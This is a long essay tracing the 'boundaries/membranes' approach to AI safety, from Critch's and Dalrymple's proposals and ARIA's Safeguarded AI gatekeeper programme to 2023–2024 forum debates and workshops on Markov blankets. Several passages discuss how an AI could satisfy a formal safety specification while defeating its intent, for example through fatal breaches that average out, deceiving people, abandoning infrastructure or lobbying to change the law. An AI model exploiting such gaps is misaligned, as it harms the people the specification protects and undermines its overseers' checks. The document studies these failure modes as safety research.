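An AI that takes over the economy and later stops maintaining it can kill everyone without crossing a boundary. Lakin had replied that breaking a promise of support would be theft. Dalrymple gave a better answer in his comments under the 2022 post, where he wrote that $Q$ should also imply a minimum of good things, for example that everyone has access to enough resources for at least their previous standard of living. An AI that let the power stations fail would violate this even if it had promised nothing. But $Q$ then includes a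 duty to provide for people, and someone has to define a standard of living inside the world-model.

The time limits make this objection more pressing. A system that builds infrastructure on a planetary scale and then shuts down on schedule will stop maintaining what it built. The plan would therefore also need to require that people can run whatever the system leaves behind without its help.

The reader who raised the case of the economy also listed intrusions that most people would approve of, including surgery and killing Hitler in 1940. In the comments on the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, Lakin replied that consent removes the conflict in the case of surgery, but not in every case. Consent can't resolve the Hitler example, and Lakin wondered whether the rule should be to minimise the total number of violations. He disliked how close this came to utilitarianism and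 left the question open.

The two rules conflict when killing one person would prevent five murders. An AI that must never cross a boundary lets the five die, while an AI that minimises violations kills the one. The second AI would have to make such calculations about everybody constantly, and would have a reason to interfere wherever it predicted a crime. The first is much easier to check and much less dangerous when its predictions are wrong. That seems a good reason to accept the worse result in the case of Hitler when people can't fully trust the system.

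The same reader also claimed more generally that no finite set of prohibitions could ensure existential safety. They accepted that boundaries could be formalised and mattered for ethics, but doubted that a simple winning rule followed from them. The examples support this only in part. Failing to kill a tyrant is a serious moral failure, but it isn't human extinction, so it doesn't refute a hypothesis about existential safety. The example of the abandoned economy does refute the idea that boundaries alone are sufficient, but Dalrymple was already relying on more than boundaries.

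Some boundaries have to be chosen. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* pointed out that property rights and the sovereignty of towns depend on culture, local law and custom, and vary widely. The commenter raised similar questions even about the body, asking when a fetus or baby gets its own boundary, whether euthanasia is always a violation, and how much of a toxin one person may give another, since everyone exhales carbon dioxide around other people and many people serve others alcohol.

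The commenter saw an advantage in allowing for choice, because developers could then build systems to match the boundaries that the law already protects, rather than enforce only the part of the law that can be derived objectively. However, this gives up some of what made boundaries attractive. Critch had argued that different observers can detect the same boundary by measuring information, but measuring a field won't reveal who owns it. Legal boundaries can also move when the law changes, so an AI that respects only the current law could lobby to change it. The commenter guessed that boundaries that arise without any choice might be enough to preserve life, which would cover the existential part of Dalrymple's aims and leave out much of the rest.

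Another objection is that short rules may no longer be necessary. A reader of *Safety First* argued that any transformative AI built in the next decade or so would almost certainly contain a large language model, trained on an enormous amount of text about what people like and dislike. Anyone with enough control over such a system to stop it killing people could also tell it not to do anything its language model predicts people would object to, at least without checking with them first. The reader agreed that not killing everyone is a much simpler target, comparing it to a zoo's manual for keeping orangutans alive, which might run to a few hundred pages, but argued that simplicity matters only if the target has to fit into a mathematical or software framework that can't handle more.

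That is the situation in Dalrymple's plan. A model checker can prove things only about a formal statement, and a language model's judgement of what people would dislike isn't one. In his replies in 2022, he described the informal ways people judge outcomes as buggy and inconsistent, and compared a formal specification to the laws that have helped reduce bad behaviour by drawing increasingly precise lines. The case for boundaries therefore depends on the case for proof, because a short definition of a violation is much less valuable if testing and the good sense of language models are enough.

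A reader who summarised the plan in those comments pointed out that a capable search for policies that satisfy any formal condition will find gaps between its wording and what people meant. This makes the weaknesses in Critch's measures dangerous, because a search could find policies that cause a fatal breach but still score well when averaged over a long period, or that harm people only by lying to them. The reader thought that if the approach worked, there should be a small example of it working, and understood Dalrymple to agree and to have one on his list of things to demonstrate.

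### What ARIA funded instead

Dalrymple got the chance to test much of the plan at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. He published the first version of his programme's thesis in February 2024, the same month as his dialogue with Lakin. In March he added a note to the Open Agency Architecture post saying that the thesis had largely superseded it. He no longer used that name as a proper noun, but he still considered the programme an example of the approach.

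*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposes a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand the consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. The proposal keeps the main parts of the old plan: a mathematical model that people can audit, a specification of what is safe, and a proof that the system satisfies it. But the text of version 1.1 does not mention boundaries or Markov blankets, even in its appendix of research questions for theorists, which covers subjects such as version control for scientific knowledge and combining proofs about parts of a system into a proof about the whole.

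The specifications in the thesis are statements about probabilities. Dalrymple's example sets an upper limit on the chance that the AI harms someone who would not have been harmed if it had done nothing. In symbols, the condition is roughly

$$P(\text{injured with the AI, but not if it had done nothing})\le p$$

Suppose an AI manages an electricity grid. Without it, there is a 3 in 10,000 chance that a winter blackout injures a patient in the north. With it, that risk disappears, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a blackout injures a patient in the south. Although the AI makes injuries less likely overall, the probability in the formula is still 1 in 10,000, because the southern patient would have been fine without it. Preventing injuries in the north doesn't reduce that probability. In this respect the specification resembles the features in the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, which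 could never score above zero.

The hard part of applying this formula is defining "injured", since someone still has to decide whether a surgeon's incision counts. Dalrymple wanted specialists to write such definitions for each application, and he set aside part of the programme for social scientists to work out how the people affected could agree on acceptable risks. His approach is closer to the commenter's chosen boundaries than to a natural abstraction that any observer could find. It also suits the applications he proposed, such as balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and planning clinical trials. Engineers already know what a blackout is, for example, and can prevent one without a general theory of living systems.

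The abandoned economy is a problem for this formula too, because the formula requires a date from which the AI "does nothing". If the comparison is with a world in which the AI never acted, all the deaths count as harm, because people would still be running their own economy. If the comparison instead starts on the day the AI stops work, none of the deaths count, because stopping is the same as doing nothing.

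*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a May 2024 paper by Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others, places the programme in a wider family of methods. Each method combines a world-model, a safety specification and a verifier that checks the AI against them. The paper also ranks ways of verifying a system, and Dalrymple used this ranking in the revised thesis. He was interested in levels 7 to 9, which range from an adversarial search for the worst case to proven upper limits on the chance of violating the specification.

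The goal had also shifted. A reader of *Safety First* had taken the original proposal to be a plan for an AI just powerful enough to ethically stop the spread of dangerous systems, so that no rogue AI would exist. The thesis instead describes defending humanity against future rogue AIs. That defence was a long-term application, and during the programme the specifications were to focus on harm caused from within the system. The programme therefore did not set out to specify the earlier idea of an AI that protects everyone's boundaries from everyone else.

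Sources differ on the programme's funding and length. Lakin wrote in February 2024 that Dalrymple had about £50 million over three years. The figure is about £60 million in Nora Ammann's MATS profile and £59 million in *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with Dalrymple. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the second version of the thesis, Ammann dates the programme from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, which is closer to three and a half years.

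In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general-purpose AI had improved so quickly that it no longer made sense to develop specialised systems to use the programme's tools, and it was better to broaden the tools. Ammann reports that £18 million went to the tools instead. She adds that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

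The new thesis uses the word "boundary" only in its everyday senses, for the limits of an organisation or the line between hardware and software. Its example of a specification is still an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where engineers build the separations and don't have to discover them. One of Ammann's precedents is seL4, an operating-system kernel that withstood expert attacks on real systems running it, including a helicopter. It controls access through capabilities, as Miller's systems do, so the programme has returned to one of the agenda's sources without using Critch's definition.

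ARIA (2026) announced in April that Dalrymple had handed the programme over to Ammann after almost three years as its director, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page now lists him as technical advisor. His views have also changed. In 2022 he told a commenter that he would prefer to trust AI systems as something like virtuous moral agents, but feared that nobody would learn how to build them in time. According to the AI-written introduction to the Cognitive Revolution episode, he now puts the chance of catastrophe below 5 per cent, down from over 70 per cent in 2022. He believes that some recent models have begun to show wisdom, and he is working on ways to cultivate it.

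## 2023: forum posts, the name "membranes" and a dispute over Markov blankets

By early 2023, the writing on boundaries and AI safety was spread over Critch's sequence, Dalrymple's plan and a number of comment threads. Chris Lakin, who posted on LessWrong as Chipmonk, began collecting it. In April he created a forum tag, *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]* (2023), and on its page he describes himself as an enthusiast. On 3 May he posted *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, in which he tried to list every post that connected boundaries with AI safety. He thought the subject was booming, but just four people, Critch, Garrabrant, Dalrymple and Miller, account for most of the entries, and much of the material by Garrabrant and Miller was older work on other subjects.

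### Couriers, modules and poker

Allison Duettmann works at the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on emerging technologies, and Miller is a senior fellow there. She, Miller and Christine Peterson had recast AI alignment as a problem of secure cooperation between people and machines. In April 2023, *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches* (Duettmann, 2023) connected that work with Critch's and Dalrymple's.

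She explained the security side with the example of a parcel delivery. Someone sending a present could let the courier into the house to fetch it, but then he could steal anything. If they hand him only the parcel, the worst he can do is lose or damage it. Computer scientists call this the principle of least authority, which means that whoever receives a request should get only the rights they need to carry it out. The courier can give a colleague the parcel and the right to deliver it, but not access to the house, which he never had.

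Consent therefore has a definite form in an object-capability system. A reference lets an object make a request, and the receiving object's own program determines what the request does. Duettmann left open how to extend Critch's definition to cover boundary protocols such as software interfaces, spoken consent and an administrator's login. Security engineers have an easier job than Critch because they decide what the references are and can stop anything from acting without one, whereas the human body has no such references. The system's rules also don't prevent persuasion, so a courier who talks his way into the house breaks none of them.

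Lakin copied Wentworth's questions from a comment listing what Wentworth didn't understand about agents. Wentworth asked whether boundaries appear in complex systems by default, or only when something like training or natural selection produces them. He also asked why living things are so modular, meaning that their parts interact much more within themselves than with one another, and how modular trained neural networks are. His other questions were how much optimization, measured in bits, it takes to create a boundary or maintain an existing one, and what selection pressures act on the channels that cross it.

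A commenter on the compilation cited work by Dalton Sakthivadivel as showing that boundaries are everywhere in systems with many variables. If so, an AI could infer little from a boundary about whether anything inside is alive, and an AI meant to protect people would need another way to identify them. If boundaries instead require selection or training, finding one is evidence that such a process took place.

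*Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms*, written soon after *Acausal normalcy*, tried to support Critch's guess that strangers will converge on respecting boundaries. It begins with an example in the style of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone selling a used computer hopes for $500 to $800, and a buyer is willing to pay $400 to $600, so they might settle on $550. If the buyer notices that the seller looks pleased, he can push the price lower. The second example is "angle shooting" in poker, where a player deceives the others to get information, for example by pretending to match a bet without putting in the full amount.

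Neither example is a breach by Critch's measures. The seller's pleasure shows on his face, so exfiltration is zero, and the poker players see the chips with their own eyes, so infiltration is zero. The post addresses this by letting the interior grow. At an honest table, a player can include the others' reliable behaviour in his predictions, so a deception makes those predictions much worse. Players who dislike being deceived move to a table where people follow the norms. The post concludes that such tables will prevail, as cooperators can in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

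This gives people a reason to prefer predictable company, but people who always cheat are predictable too. Repeated games can also support almost any stable norm, which is the problem Critch started from in July 2022. One reader asked what it meant for the viscera to have a "shape" and requested a concrete example, but nobody answered.

### Why "membranes"

By 28 May 2023, Lakin and others had decided that the word "boundaries" was causing confusion, and they announced in *“Membranes” is better terminology than “boundaries” alone* (2023) that they would write "boundaries/membranes" instead. In ordinary speech, someone who complains that being yelled at crosses their boundaries is stating a rule about how others should treat them. Such rules vary from person to person, and Lakin would call them preferences. He wanted a word for something that exists regardless of anyone's preferences. The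 confusion had delayed his own understanding of the idea for all of December.

Lakin meant only boundaries that a living system maintains, such as a border that an army defends, which may disappear if the army goes home. He didn't mean lines that need no upkeep, such as one on a map or between two similar concepts. This is why he couldn't find a boundary in Critch's example of work/life balance.

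One reader pointed out that people sometimes back up their social rules with threats, including of violence, so the distinction is a matter of degree. Lakin answered that if threats counted, he could draw his boundary around another person and shoot anyone he disliked who tried to talk to them. He said he can tell that other people are sovereign because he can't control them, whereas he can control rocks. By that test, people would stop being sovereign once an AI could control them, which is when they would most need protection.

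Critch defended the word "boundaries" in the comments. He thought LessWrong's readers, and effective altruists especially, underestimated how often social norms concern boundaries, and he had chosen the word to make them notice. He also switched to "membrane" or "causal separation" when people got confused. But he hoped to replace the idea that norms *are* boundaries with the observation that norms are often about when and how to cross one. Both men had a point, since norms and boundaries are distinct but hard to separate in cases like that of Alex and his boss, where only a norm maintains the boundary.

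The name "membranes" caught on only partly. In an earlier version of the tag page, Chipmonk wrote that "some of us" had chosen not to use "boundaries" alone. In the later version, he wrote only that he often uses "membranes".

### Does an intact boundary keep someone safe?

Lakin argued for defining safety in terms of boundaries in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (3 January 2024). He wrote that a bacterium survives only if its membrane stays intact, a nation keeps its sovereignty only if nobody invades, and a mind keeps its integrity only if it can resist manipulation. He suggested that one could largely formalize an agent's safety as the preservation of its membrane, and could measure breaches by infiltration. An AI could then respect a bacterium without working out the bacterium's preferences.

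In these examples, an intact boundary is necessary for safety. To define safety, it must also be sufficient. Lakin claimed this too, writing that people don't die if nobody violates their physical boundary. Starvation is an obvious exception, and he conceded that membranes capture only "a good chunk" of what safety should mean. A month later, in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he again limited the claim to "a lot (but not all!)". An intact boundary isn't strictly necessary either, because surgical patients survive having their skin cut open.

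The post received 46 comments, more than any other on *Boundaries (membranes) for AI safety*, Lakin's list of his best posts. One reader asked about seven awkward cases, and Dalrymple answered each one.

| Case | Is it a breach? | Dalrymple's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by talking | Probably not | Ordinary speech reaches the mind through the senses in the usual way |
| Destroying all their food sources | Almost surely not | Safety needs separate goals, such as providing food and clean water |
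| Withholding a cure from someone who is dying | Definitely not | Failing to help has no effect compared with doing nothing |
| Enclosing their house in concrete while they are inside | Probably | People can normally walk out into the street |
| Giving them food they would have bought anyway | Probably not | They can still refuse it |
| Offering a bad trade to someone swayed by another person's advertisement | Definitely not | Whoever offers the trade did not create the weakness |
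| Showing them the advertisement | Maybe | It depends on whether the advertisement works in the usual ways |

Dalrymple based these answers on a definition. He starts with a simplified model of a person in which all influence goes through the boundary. He compares it with the best model that divides the world in the same way but lets influence cross anywhere. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the first model's predictions worse relative to the second's:

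$$\text{piercing}=\Delta\big(\mathrm{Err}_{\text{boundary}}-\mathrm{Err}_{\text{unrestricted}}\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{Err}$ is a model's prediction error, and $\Delta$ is the change that the action causes.

The concrete counts as a breach because the simplified model predicts that the person can move between nearby streets. Dalrymple added that if the person is already a prisoner, more concrete doesn't make the predictions any worse, so it isn't a further breach. The definition therefore protects whatever condition people are already in, however bad. Advertising has the same problem, since familiar kinds of manipulation would be allowed. Dalrymple called this a weak point of the concept. He thought boundaries would need additional rules against psychological harm, such as forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from sending people messages at all. One reader thought such a ban probably wouldn't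 be considered, because countries and advertisers have reasons to keep manipulating people.

Another commenter wrote that viruses generally don't break through a cell's membrane; the cell lets them in. It also lets in nutrients, and the commenter couldn't distinguish the two cases without referring to preferences, which boundaries were supposed to make unnecessary. One could answer that the virus goes on to damage the cell, but then the violation depends on the result of the crossing rather than the crossing itself.

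In a further objection, Bob wants to hurt Steve and remembers what Steve cares about, so he creates minds that Steve would care about and hurts them without telling Steve. Nothing crosses Steve's boundary. The reader who invented the case admitted that one could patch the definition to exclude it, but argued that people can only patch the holes they can find, and an AI cleverer than they are could find others. The reader thought it better to aim for an AI that doesn't want to hurt Steve.

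Another reader generalized the objection, claiming that any precise definition of a membrane will either be unworkable or allow simple ways to torture or destroy the agent inside. Someone replied that the reader had given no argument for this. Dalrymple's answers give the claim some support, since they include two ways for a person to die without a breach. This is a bigger problem for Lakin's hope that membranes would capture most of safety than for Dalrymple's plan, which already relied on more than boundaries.

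In what appears to be his reply, Lakin partly retreated from his May 2023 claim that membranes are universal, in the sense that perhaps every observer could see them. He no longer wanted to regard piercing as necessarily objective, and asked who was in the best position to prevent it. He thought people should usually learn to be less distractible instead of blaming others, though society rightly blames whoever blows an airhorn in someone's ear. Later that January, *Protecting agent boundaries* (2024) listed ways technology could help people defend themselves, including faster vaccines, strong encryption, and AI assistants for legal matters and negotiation.

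### The grasshopper

To measure infiltration, one first has to find the boundary. On 20 November 2023, six weeks before Lakin's post on safety, Demski published an argument that Markov blankets can't locate the boundary of an agent that moves about. He credited the argument to Sam Eisenstat, another researcher on the theory of agents, and aimed it mainly at Critch.

*Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* treats a blanket as a fixed set of nodes in a diagram of nodes and arrows, like the one for the weather, the wall and the room. In a purely physical model, each node might describe what occupies one small region of space at one moment. If an agent sits still or moves at a predictable velocity, we can identify in advance the nodes that will contain it. But we can't do this for almost everything we would call an agent, because it changes course in response to its surroundings.

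Demski had explained the problem to Lakin with the example of a grasshopper that may hop in either of two directions, depending on what it senses. The diagram has to represent both possibilities. A blanket around both landing places therefore encloses some empty air whichever way the grasshopper goes, while a blanket that encloses neither place no longer contains the grasshopper once it hops.

Each further hop makes this worse. If every hop goes one step left or right, the grasshopper could be in any of eleven places after ten hops. The nodes surrounding all eleven may form a valid Markov blanket, but they enclose a whole patch of lawn, and treating them as the grasshopper's boundary would mean that a beetle entering the patch had entered the grasshopper.

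Demski ruled out waiting to see which way the grasshopper goes before drawing the blanket, because a blanket is defined by the model's probabilities before anyone learns the values. Once all the values are known, everything is trivially independent of everything else, so any set of nodes is a blanket. One could instead build a model with a node for the grasshopper, wherever it is, but anyone who can build that model has already found the grasshopper and doesn't need a blanket to find it.

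### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth replied that the argument applies only to what he called "structural" blankets, which are sets of nodes that cut the diagram in two. More generally, a blanket can be any variable that makes the inside independent of the outside, including one calculated from many nodes. Skin temperature can be part of such a blanket even if it sometimes depends on the left landing place and sometimes on the right.

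Suppose a shadow falls on the left or the right with equal probability, and the grasshopper hops to the other side. The air at each landing place is independently hot or cold, also with equal probability, and the inside of the grasshopper soon matches the air where it lands. Let $T_L$ and $T_R$ be the air temperatures on the left and right, $S$ the side with the shadow, and $V$ the temperature inside the grasshopper. Someone who knows both air temperatures can predict $V$ when they are equal, which happens half the time. Otherwise they also need to know where the shadow fell. So

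$$I(V;S\mid T_L,T_R)=0.5\text{ bits}$$

and the two fixed thermometers do not form a blanket. Now let $B$ be the air temperature wherever the grasshopper lands:

$$B=\begin{cases}T_R & \text{if the shadow is on the left}\\ T_L & \text{if the shadow is on the right}\end{cases}$$

$B$ determines $V$, so once $B$ is known, the shadow and the two thermometers give no further information about $V$. $B$ is therefore a Markov blanket. It follows the grasshopper even though it is a single variable with a fixed definition.

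Demski accepted the reply and marked his post, *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, "no longer endorsed". A podcast recording of the post includes this first retraction. Lakin then removed the grasshopper objection from his summary of Critch's mathematics. He also reported that three other alignment researchers didn't understand the objection and disagreed with it a lot.

Demski later narrowed his concession by changing the label in the title to "Unless they're non-causal". He explained that he had unnecessarily assumed that a Markov blanket must relate neatly to a causal model.

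The objection may not apply to Critch's definition. One commenter pointed out that Critch defines the boundary as a function of the state of the world, so its physical parts can change as the world does. Demski guessed that this would turn out to be equivalent to Wentworth's reply. He also thought that Critch perhaps shouldn't have called his boundaries Markov blankets, since they are only approximate.

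Wentworth had expected more objections, so he raised one himself. He argued that someone who doesn't know where the agent will be presumably doesn't know which variable is its blanket, and concluded that the simplest version of the idea lacks something to do with "where the agent is". Demski found this confusing, because knowing that skin temperature and similar variables form a blanket doesn't tell anyone where the skin is. The example supports Demski's point, since someone who learns only that $B$ is hot still doesn't know which way the grasshopper went.

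But a physical model of the lawn doesn't contain the definition of $B$, which someone had to write. In a discussion of Lakin's summary, one reader argued that regions of space shouldn't be treated as basic, and that physics could start with objects and treat position as one of their properties. Another participant asked how an AI would locate those properties to begin with.

Wentworth's reply also loses causal information that Critch needs. When blankets consist of nodes in a causal diagram, the arrows show which nodes are inputs, which are outputs, and what would happen if someone changed one of them. After talking to Eisenstat again, Demski thought this information would be difficult to recover for variables unrelated to the causal diagram. In the example, one could change $B$ from cold to hot by warming the air where the grasshopper lands, or by moving the shadow so that the grasshopper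 lands somewhere already hot. These changes affect the rest of the lawn differently, and Critch's approach to counterfactuals depends on knowing which one is meant.

A commenter proposed defining a simpler causal model on top of the physical one, with every intervention in the physical model matching an intervention in the simpler one. That could restore inputs and outputs, but nobody in the discussion built such a model for an agent that moves.

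### Programs that look for moving blankets

Another commenter on Demski's post argued that blankets can move and exchange matter with their surroundings, and that blankets alone don't define objects because every node has one. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm based on similar ideas. The algorithm receives measurements of many small elements, such as points along a fuse, with no information about which ones belong together. At every moment it labels each element as object, boundary or environment, and summarizes the elements under each label with a few hidden variables.

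Two restrictions make the boundary a Markov blanket. The object's variables and the environment's variables can't affect each other directly, and an element can't change from environment to object without first being part of the boundary. The algorithm searches for the labels and the rules of motion that explain the measurements most simply.

Their test with a burning fuse most resembles the grasshopper case. After training on 200 simulated flames, the algorithm labelled the flame as an object and the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary, although Friston had held in 2013 that a candle flame has no blanket. The labels moved along the fuse with the flame and disappeared when it went out. This shows that an algorithm can find a moving boundary without being told where the object is, which largely answers Wentworth's worry.

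A Markov blanket alone is not enough to identify an object, because, as Beck and Ramstead acknowledge, any system has a vast number of moving blankets. They choose among them by preferring the simplest description of the whole system. Even then, several answers can be sensible, whereas Critch had hoped that different observers would find the same boundaries. Beck and Ramstead tested the algorithm on Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball that swings in at one end sends another out at the other. The most common solution labelled the moving balls as the object and the still balls as the environment. The second most common labelled the still balls as the boundary, with the object on one side and the environment on the other.

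The algorithm also detects objects in general, not people or living things specifically. In a simulated cell, it gave the membrane a new label after the membrane grew structures like flagella, so it treated one changing part as two objects. A system protecting people would have to track them through much bigger changes. Beck and Ramstead warn that the present version can't be relied on for prediction, because it treats nonlinear effects as noise and its labels become uninformative once the measurements stop. Dalrymple's plan would need reliable predictions to check policies in advance.

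A boundary can also follow something accurately without being a Markov blanket. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) studied spots in a simulated chemical reaction. The spots consume one chemical, produce another, and grow, divide, compete and die. Pearson located each spot by its high concentration of the second chemical, then compared the concentration in its core with that in a ring just outside. These variables moved with the spot, as Wentworth's reply allows.

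Across about 96,000 observations, the core and the ring shared about 0.11 bits of information. If the flow of chemicals across the edge were a Markov blanket, this figure would drop to zero once the flow was known, but it rose to about 0.19 bits. According to Pearson, it rose because the flow depends on the difference between the two sides. Knowing the flow links the inside and the outside of a spot, much as knowing whether two independent coin tosses match lets someone who sees one coin work out the other.

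The concentrations at the edge did better, but still left about 0.09 bits. To separate a spot from what lay beyond, Pearson had to include a band of its surroundings about as thick as the spot's radius. He noted that this would happen in any medium where influence is short-range.

These results count more against Friston's claims than against Critch's definition. Pearson compared the inside and outside at the same moment, when the two can match without any infiltration, as with the person who remembers a mountain. He also used averages and a few candidate blankets, so a fuller description of the edge might work better. But he had to find the spots by their concentration before he could test any blanket, and Demski had said that someone who has already found the agent doesn't need a blanket.

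There may also be no single boundary to find. Before Critch's sequence, the philosopher Andy Clark had argued in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that the blankets of living things are neither unique nor stationary. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes replacing the single blanket around an organism with many nested and partly overlapping blankets that change over time and belong to processes such as metabolism and sensing. An AI told not to cross a person's boundary would then need to know which blankets count, because eating crosses some of them.

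## February and April 2024: the two workshops

A week after Demski published his grasshopper objection, Lakin invited applications for a small meeting in Austin, Texas. He hoped its participants would choose research directions and practical projects, and work out what a formal language for an ethics based on boundaries would need. Lakin (2023), in *Apply to the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop for AI Safety*, listed five questions for them:

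- How can boundaries help with safety?
- What, formally, is a boundary protocol?
- Critch's definition depends on physical time. How could it use "logical time" instead, where the order of events comes from what depends on what?
- Which fields already have theories and working examples of such boundaries?
- Which practical projects would soonest help researchers build and check safety methods based on boundaries?

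Dalrymple raised two of these problems, protocols and time, in the dialogue with Lakin that appeared four days before the meeting.

### The Conceptual Boundaries Workshop

The workshop ran from 10 to 12 February 2024. Lakin named thirteen participants, including himself, Critch, Garrabrant, Dalrymple, Demski and Duettmann. Duettmann had worked with Miller on cooperation between people and machines, but Miller is not on the list.

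Jeff Beck and Manuel Baltieri knew Markov blankets from scientific research. Beck later co-wrote the algorithm that finds moving blankets, and Baltieri works on artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, robots and chemistry. Adam Goldstein and Alex Zhu later attended a workshop on active inference and category theory at the Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute in Berkeley. Lisa Thiergart and Tushant Jha, known as TJ, came from AI safety. Evan Miyazono, Lakin's co-organiser, was the thirteenth participant. He has a doctorate in applied physics and had just started Atlas Computing to develop the Open Agency Architecture. Dalrymple had once been on his team at the technology company Protocol Labs.

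Lakin had also advertised for people who knew about gap junctions, the channels between cells that Levin studies, but the list includes no obvious specialist in them.

The organisers treated the February workshop as exploratory, a chance to see what one might want to do with boundaries. It didn't settle the main terms, and in April mathematicians at the second workshop were still hoping to negotiate what "boundary" and "boundary violation" should mean. The organisers also learned from the first workshop to set aside a long block of time for writing, and they gave most of a day to it at the second.

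### What Lakin asked for and what he got

The February workshop got its funding from the Foresight Institute, the donor Blake Borgeson and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for reducing risks to humanity's future. Lakin gave the amount only for the fund's grant, $5,000, and said he could spend it on later projects.

In an earlier version of the announcement, posted under his forum name, Chipmonk, he wrote that the worst outcome would be "a bunch of promised follow-ups that result in nothing". He therefore looked for guests who could carry out the plans, such as doctoral students in need of a new project, as well as guests who could make them.

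On Manifund, a website where donors pick charitable projects to support, Lakin (2023) called the two groups "chefs" and "cooks". Chefs such as Critch, Garrabrant and Dalrymple would choose directions and help think up projects, and cooks would do the work. He wanted money ready in advance so that nobody had to wait months for a grant. He arrived at $40,000 by assuming that four cooks would each need $10,000 for a month. Austin Chen, one of Manifund's founders, gave $1,000. Chen had found a lecture by Lakin interesting but thought the work was at a very early stage, and he kept the gift small because they were friends.

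Lakin promised in his Manifund request for the $40,000 to return the money if the workshop produced no project worth funding. But by 13 January 2024 he had noticed that the people he had invited all seemed to already have research funding. He now mainly wanted to pay for a second, larger workshop, which Dalrymple had asked him to plan. He sought up to $93,392 for it and expected to need about $75,000.

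On 9 February, the day before the first workshop began, Lakin reported that he had received $40,000 from ACX Grants, which Scott Alexander runs through his blog Astral Codex Ten. Lakin later described the grant as money for "boundaries projects and workshops", a broader purpose than a seed fund for cooks. With the $5,000 and the $1,000, contributions of known size total $46,000, about half the maximum he had sought for the second workshop alone. It isn't clear how he divided the grant between projects and the workshop, or who covered the rest.

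### Four days in Berkeley

Lakin, Baltieri and Miyazono organised the Mathematical Boundaries Workshop to build mathematical models of boundaries, and invited people who tend to approach problems mathematically. Many were category theorists, and others worked on artificial life. Category theory studies mathematical structures through the maps between them, and its applied branch uses those maps to describe how large systems are built from smaller ones.

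Fewer of the February participants returned in April than the organisers had intended, because many weren't available, and the approach changed with the participants. Dalrymple couldn't come either, which was a real loss. The organisers wanted a model opinionated enough to be useful, and he had a specific use in mind, because he needed a safety condition that a computer could check. In his absence Miyazono did much of the moderating, and afterwards judged that he hadn't known enough mathematics for the job. He thanked Baltieri and Brendan Fong of the Topos Institute for taking charge.

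Lakin had announced a five-day workshop, but it lasted four days, from Thursday to Sunday. His announcement that it was under way is dated 11 April, a Thursday, on the forum tag maintained by Chipmonk, so the workshop probably ran from 11 to 14 April. By Sunday some participants were leaving and visitors were arriving, which left about three working days.

### Gliders

Martin Biehl, an artificial-life researcher at Cross Labs in Japan, gave the talk on Thursday. The long discussion afterwards displaced the planned timetable. The participants then split into two groups. One looked for a formalism that would specify a thing by the wholes it takes part in, such as a heart by what it does in a body, instead of building wholes out of parts. The other wanted to describe gliders as closed dynamical systems.

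A glider is a pattern of five live cells in the Game of Life, which is played on a grid of square cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. Every four steps, the glider's shape reappears one square further along a diagonal, so it travels across the grid for as long as nothing gets in its way.

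A dynamical system is a set of possible states with a rule for how the state changes, and it is closed if nothing outside it affects the change. The whole grid is closed, but a glider is closed only while its surroundings are empty. If we look at a small patch around the glider and don't know what lies beyond, the rule may no longer give a single answer. Suppose a live cell at the edge of the patch has three live neighbours that we can see and one neighbour that we can't. The cell survives if the hidden neighbour is dead, but dies if it is alive, because it then has four live neighbours.

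The Thursday group proposed tracking both possibilities with a "possibilistic" model, which lists what could happen next without giving probabilities. With two visible live neighbours instead of three, the list would have only one entry, because the cell survives whether the hidden neighbour is alive or dead. With such a model, one can treat the patch as a closed system whose next state is sometimes uncertain.

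Gliders are a good test for a theory of boundaries because they have the grasshopper's problem in a very simple form. As a glider moves, it is soon made of entirely different cells. The possibilistic approach would also avoid one weakness of Critch's measures, which depend on how likely one thinks each history of the world is. Two observers could agree on whether learning about the environment ever shortens the list of possible next states while disagreeing about every probability, though they would still need to agree on which histories are possible. Lists also treat a remote possibility of harm exactly like a likely one, whereas Dalrymple's limits on the probability of disaster have to distinguish between them.

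### A talk about regulators

Nathaniel Virgo's talk on Friday morning was so engaging that the participants agreed to spend the rest of the workshop on related ideas. He spoke about control theory, and in particular the 1970 claim by the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" (quoted in Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025, *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*).

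A regulator keeps something steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Conant and Ashby used "model" to mean only a fixed function from disturbances to the regulator's responses. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same disturbance in two ways, with different results, the results would vary less if it always used whichever response gave the more common result. The best regulator therefore never needs more than one response to each disturbance, and the simplest such regulator follows a fixed function. This model can be very poor, since a caretaker who closes the shutters in every kind of weather also follows a fixed function.

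Artificial life researchers had built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model inside them, which suggested to Virgo and his colleagues that the theorem does not easily extend beyond its original setting. In their 2025 paper, they developed the intuition in another way.

The workshop worked with a more general picture. Let $E$ be the set of possible states of the environment and $A$ the set of possible states of the agent. Virgo wrote a map

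$$h: E\times A\to E\times A$$

which takes the present state of both and gives the next state of both. One can then look for a "forward-closed" set of states, one that the pair never leaves once it is inside.

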